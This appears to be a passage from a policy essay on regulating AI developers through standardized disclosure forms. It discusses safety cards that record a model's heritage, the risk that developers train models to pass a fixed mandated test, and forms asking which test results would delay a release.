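If a developer wrote "rarely" on this form, the field would count as empty, and an official could see that in a minute without running a test. Fixed definitions would also let customers compare developers, which they can't do if one counts every forbidden action and another counts only those that caused damage. Dated corrections would show which customers relied on the old figure, and whether the same fault had come back.

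Chae and colleagues have drafted a safety card along these lines for models that anyone can download. It includes a field for the model's heritage, which a failure rate would not show. Developers often train a model on text generated by another model, and they rarely say so in a standard way. A fault in one company's model could pass to many others without their customers knowing where to look for it.

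Legislators have to decide what the form is for before choosing its fields. Shen and colleagues call the mismatch between a law's aims and the facts it collects a "specification gap". For example, a law meant to let people find out whether a developer used their personal data achieves little if the developer only has to say that its datasets contain some personal information. A form meant to protect customers should likewise cover the model they can buy, with its usual instructions and tools, not only a research version.

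Requiring developers to use a particular test method is riskier than requiring them to fill in particular fields on a form. If every developer has to run the same workplace test for five years, some will train their models to pass it, and the test will miss dangers nobody had thought of when officials wrote it. A regulator could require one common test for comparison, replace its tasks every year, and let developers report their own tests on the same form.

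Frameworks need a form too, because hedging does the most harm there. The form could include a question about whether any test result would delay a release and, if so, which result and for how long. A developer could truthfully answer "none". California made a similar point in defence of AB 587, arguing that a company with no policy had nothing to describe, but the Ninth Circuit was not persuaded. However, asking a company when it would hold back its own product is very different from asking it to define hate speech, and a customer could use the answer.
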